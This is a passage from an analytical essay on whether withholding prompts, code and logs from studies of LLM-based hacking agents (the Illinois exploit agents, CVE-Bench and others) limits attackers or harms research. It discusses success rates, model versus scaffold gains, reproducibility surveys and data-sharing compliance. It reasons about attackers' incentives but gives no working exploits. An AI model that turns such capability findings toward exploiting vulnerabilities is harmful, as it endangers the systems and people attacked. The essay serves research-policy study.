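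Changing only the scaffold has usually made a smaller difference. Kimi-K2.5 went from 20% to 37.5% on CVE-Bench when it could revise its own scaffold. *PoCEvolve* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, went from 64.6% to 71.7% on a different set of flaws when a program improved the prompts after each failure. The paper's main experiment, which gave the system less information, cost an average of about nine cents per flaw, including the failures.

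CVE-GENIE looks like an exception, but it is good evidence that dividing up a long job helps and weaker evidence that exploitation itself needs an elaborate scaffold. On the 15 easy flaws, the full system succeeded every time, while a single agent using o3 succeeded on none. However, the researchers chose these flaws because the full system had already reproduced them, so its perfect score was almost guaranteed. The single agent also had to set up the software, exploit it and write the check in one go, whereas an attacker's target is already running. The Illinois agent, also a single agent, did well when people had prepared the software.

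There is a way to separate the two causes properly. Let *S*(*m*, *s*) be the success rate of model *m* in scaffold *s* on a fixed set of flaws. Then the total improvement is

*S*(new, new) ÷ *S*(old, old) = [*S*(new, old) ÷ *S*(old, old)] × [*S*(new, new) ÷ *S*(new, old)]

The first bracket is the effect of the better model, and the second is the effect of the better scaffold. Both need *S*(new, old), the score of a new model in the old scaffold. For the April 2024 agent, only someone with the withheld prompt and code can measure that score. Kang's group could run a current model in its old agent and publish only the score, which would give an attacker almost no information but would show how much of what the agent added is now built into the models.

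Others have clearly rebuilt part of what was withheld. The coding products in *CyberBinGym* come with their own scaffolds, which companies maintain for millions of ordinary programmers. When an academic withholds a scaffold today, anyone can buy an alternative.

### What a two-page prompt can protect

Fang and colleagues had published the gist of their prompt, so only its exact wording stayed secret. Wording can matter, as the group's February 2024 tests suggested, but a person can find good wording by writing a draft, testing it and revising it. They could practise on the 15 named flaws and aim for the published score of 40%. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the prompt's secrecy could hinder only people in a narrow zone, those who could assemble an agent from a description but couldn't write and test two pages of instructions.

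The success rate may have been more useful to an attacker than the prompt, because it told him that the effort would pay. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that GPT-4 can do the job at all, and that if it can, each draft of a prompt has a one in five chance of working. After *k* failed drafts, the chance that the job is possible falls to

π(1 − *r*)ᵏ ÷ [π(1 − *r*)ᵏ + 1 − π]

where π is the initial 30% and *r* is the one in five. After five failures it is about 12%, and he might well give up. If he has read a credible paper and starts at 99%, then after the same five failures he is still at 97%, so he blames his prompt and writes a sixth. These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. The finding that nine other models scored zero would have saved him time as well, by telling him which model to pay for.

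Knowing that an agent can exploit most flaws when given their descriptions also gives IT departments a reason to patch faster, and they don't need the prompt to do so. Before publication, the group had informed OpenAI, the company that could have used the prompt to adjust its model. Withholding the prompt therefore did these defenders little harm, which is a point in its favour even if it protected little. It did more harm to security researchers who wanted to test a defence against the agent.

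Only delaying publication would have kept the idea itself from attackers, even temporarily. The group could have told OpenAI and the main security agencies, waited some months, and then published. The paper doesn't say how long OpenAI had before publication.

### What other researchers lost

The clearest sign that withholding hurt research is that other teams did not compare their agents with the Illinois ones. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed 19 papers on hacking agents up to May 2025. Seven of the papers used an earlier agent as a baseline. Five of these used PentestGPT, and two, including one from the Illinois group, used their own authors' earlier work. PentestGPT was older and needed a human helper, so it was not an obvious baseline for an agent that works alone, but it was publicly available.

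This changed once the group published prompts with CVE-Bench. *PenForge* includes the Illinois team of agents among its baselines. Meanwhile, other papers had kept citing the 2024 results without testing them. *xOffense* (2025), for example, repeats the 87% and 7% figures from April 2024 and the 42% figure from the team study.

Happe and Cito also rated how well each paper documented its tests. Readers could reconstruct the April and June 2024 test sets from the named flaws. For the February practice websites, readers had only rough categories of attack, so nobody else can build the same sites, even with the prompt.

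Publication would not have guaranteed a successful rerun either. Chen searched for papers in which a language model or agent tests real vulnerabilities and found 104, of which 59 (57%) had code or data that he could reach. He tried to run a sample of 18. Ten worked as supplied, one more worked after he installed missing components, and seven failed. If the sample is typical, the share of all such papers that a stranger could get running is

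0.57 × 11 ÷ 18 ≈ 35%

PentestGPT was among the failures. Some material had also disappeared because authors had posted it for reviewers under temporary anonymous links that had since expired. Withholding code is less of a loss than it would be if everyone else's code worked, but it is still a loss, because people can repair broken code only if they have it.

### How often "available on request" works

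Fang and colleagues promised to share the April 2024 prompt on request. There seems to be no public account of anyone requesting it or of how the group responded, so it is unclear whether anyone outside the group has received it.

Evidence from other fields is discouraging. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) asked for the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had said they would share it. Only 254 authors (14%) responded, and 122 (6.8%) sent the data. Authors who had promised to share were no more likely to do so than authors who had made no statement.

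Other surveys found somewhat better results. *Data sharing statements* reports on emails to 419 clinical research authors who had offered data on request. A third replied, 43 (10%) were able or willing to share, and another 49 agreed subject to conditions, often legal or ethical. In neuroimaging, *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* found that 52% of requests got a reply and 29% produced something useful. Requests succeeded less often when the requester didn't know the author or the paper was older. *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* reports replies from 54% of scientists who had published in leading journals, so prestige may help, although that figure measures replies rather than data received.

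None of these studies involved prompts. A prompt is easier to send than a clinical dataset, since it fits in an email and contains no patients' records. But an author who has withheld it for safety must decide whether to trust a stranger, and a busy academic may avoid that decision by not answering. A company's request gives him another reason to refuse. The results on strangers are especially worrying here because a critic outside the author's circle is the person most likely to find a mistake.

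Critics don't always report asking for what was withheld. Rohlf doesn't report asking for the April 2024 prompt. Chen complained that CVE-Bench came with a solution for only one of its 40 tasks, but doesn't report asking for the others. The one solution failed the benchmark's own grader when Chen ran it, so the others should be checked too.

Authors who promise to share withheld material on request could make that promise easier to judge by posting a running count of requests received, granted and refused. The count would reveal nothing hazardous, and a group that had granted nine out of ten requests could answer its critics much better with that figure than with a sentence in an ethics statement.

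### The main studies compared

For biology, nobody should settle the question by trying to rebuild what the authors withheld, because a successful attempt would create the hazard again.

"Unknown" in the table doesn't mean that no equivalent exists or that nobody had a reason.

| Study | Withheld | At whose wish | Stayed public | When an equivalent appeared | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
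| Coscientist preprint, April 2023 | Data, code and prompts | The authors' | Design and examples of harmless runs | Unknown | Whether the agent's dangerous plans would have worked |
| Boston hackathon, October 2023 | Labels for the key information, full chat logs | The authors' | Method, scores and excerpts | Unknown | Whether the list was complete and the scoring fair |
| Practice websites, February 2024 | Prompt, code and titles of the documents | The authors' | Tools, types of flaw, gist of the prompt | Unknown | The scores, since nobody else can rebuild the sites |
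| One-day agent, April 2024 | Prompt, code and logs | OpenAI's for the prompt, unknown for the rest | Named flaws, tools, cost and success rate | September 2025 at the latest | Whether GPT-4 copied public exploits |
| Team of agents, June 2024 | Prompts and code | OpenAI's | Named flaws and overall design | March 2025, when the same group published prompts | Whether the original prompts hinted at the flaws |
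| CVE-Bench, March 2025 | Most reference exploits | The authors' | Tasks, graders and prompts | Unknown, though some exploits were already public | Whether all the reference exploits work |
| Ransomware 3.0, August 2025 | Scripts and supporting material | The authors' | The paper | August 2025, when ESET found the program itself | Unknown |
| ARTEMIS, December 2025 | None of the agent's code | Not applicable | Code and scores | Not applicable | The scores, since outsiders can't test that network |
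| Laboratory trial, February 2026 | Participants' chat logs | Unknown | Registered plans, analysis code, criteria for success | Unknown | What the novices asked and how good the answers were |
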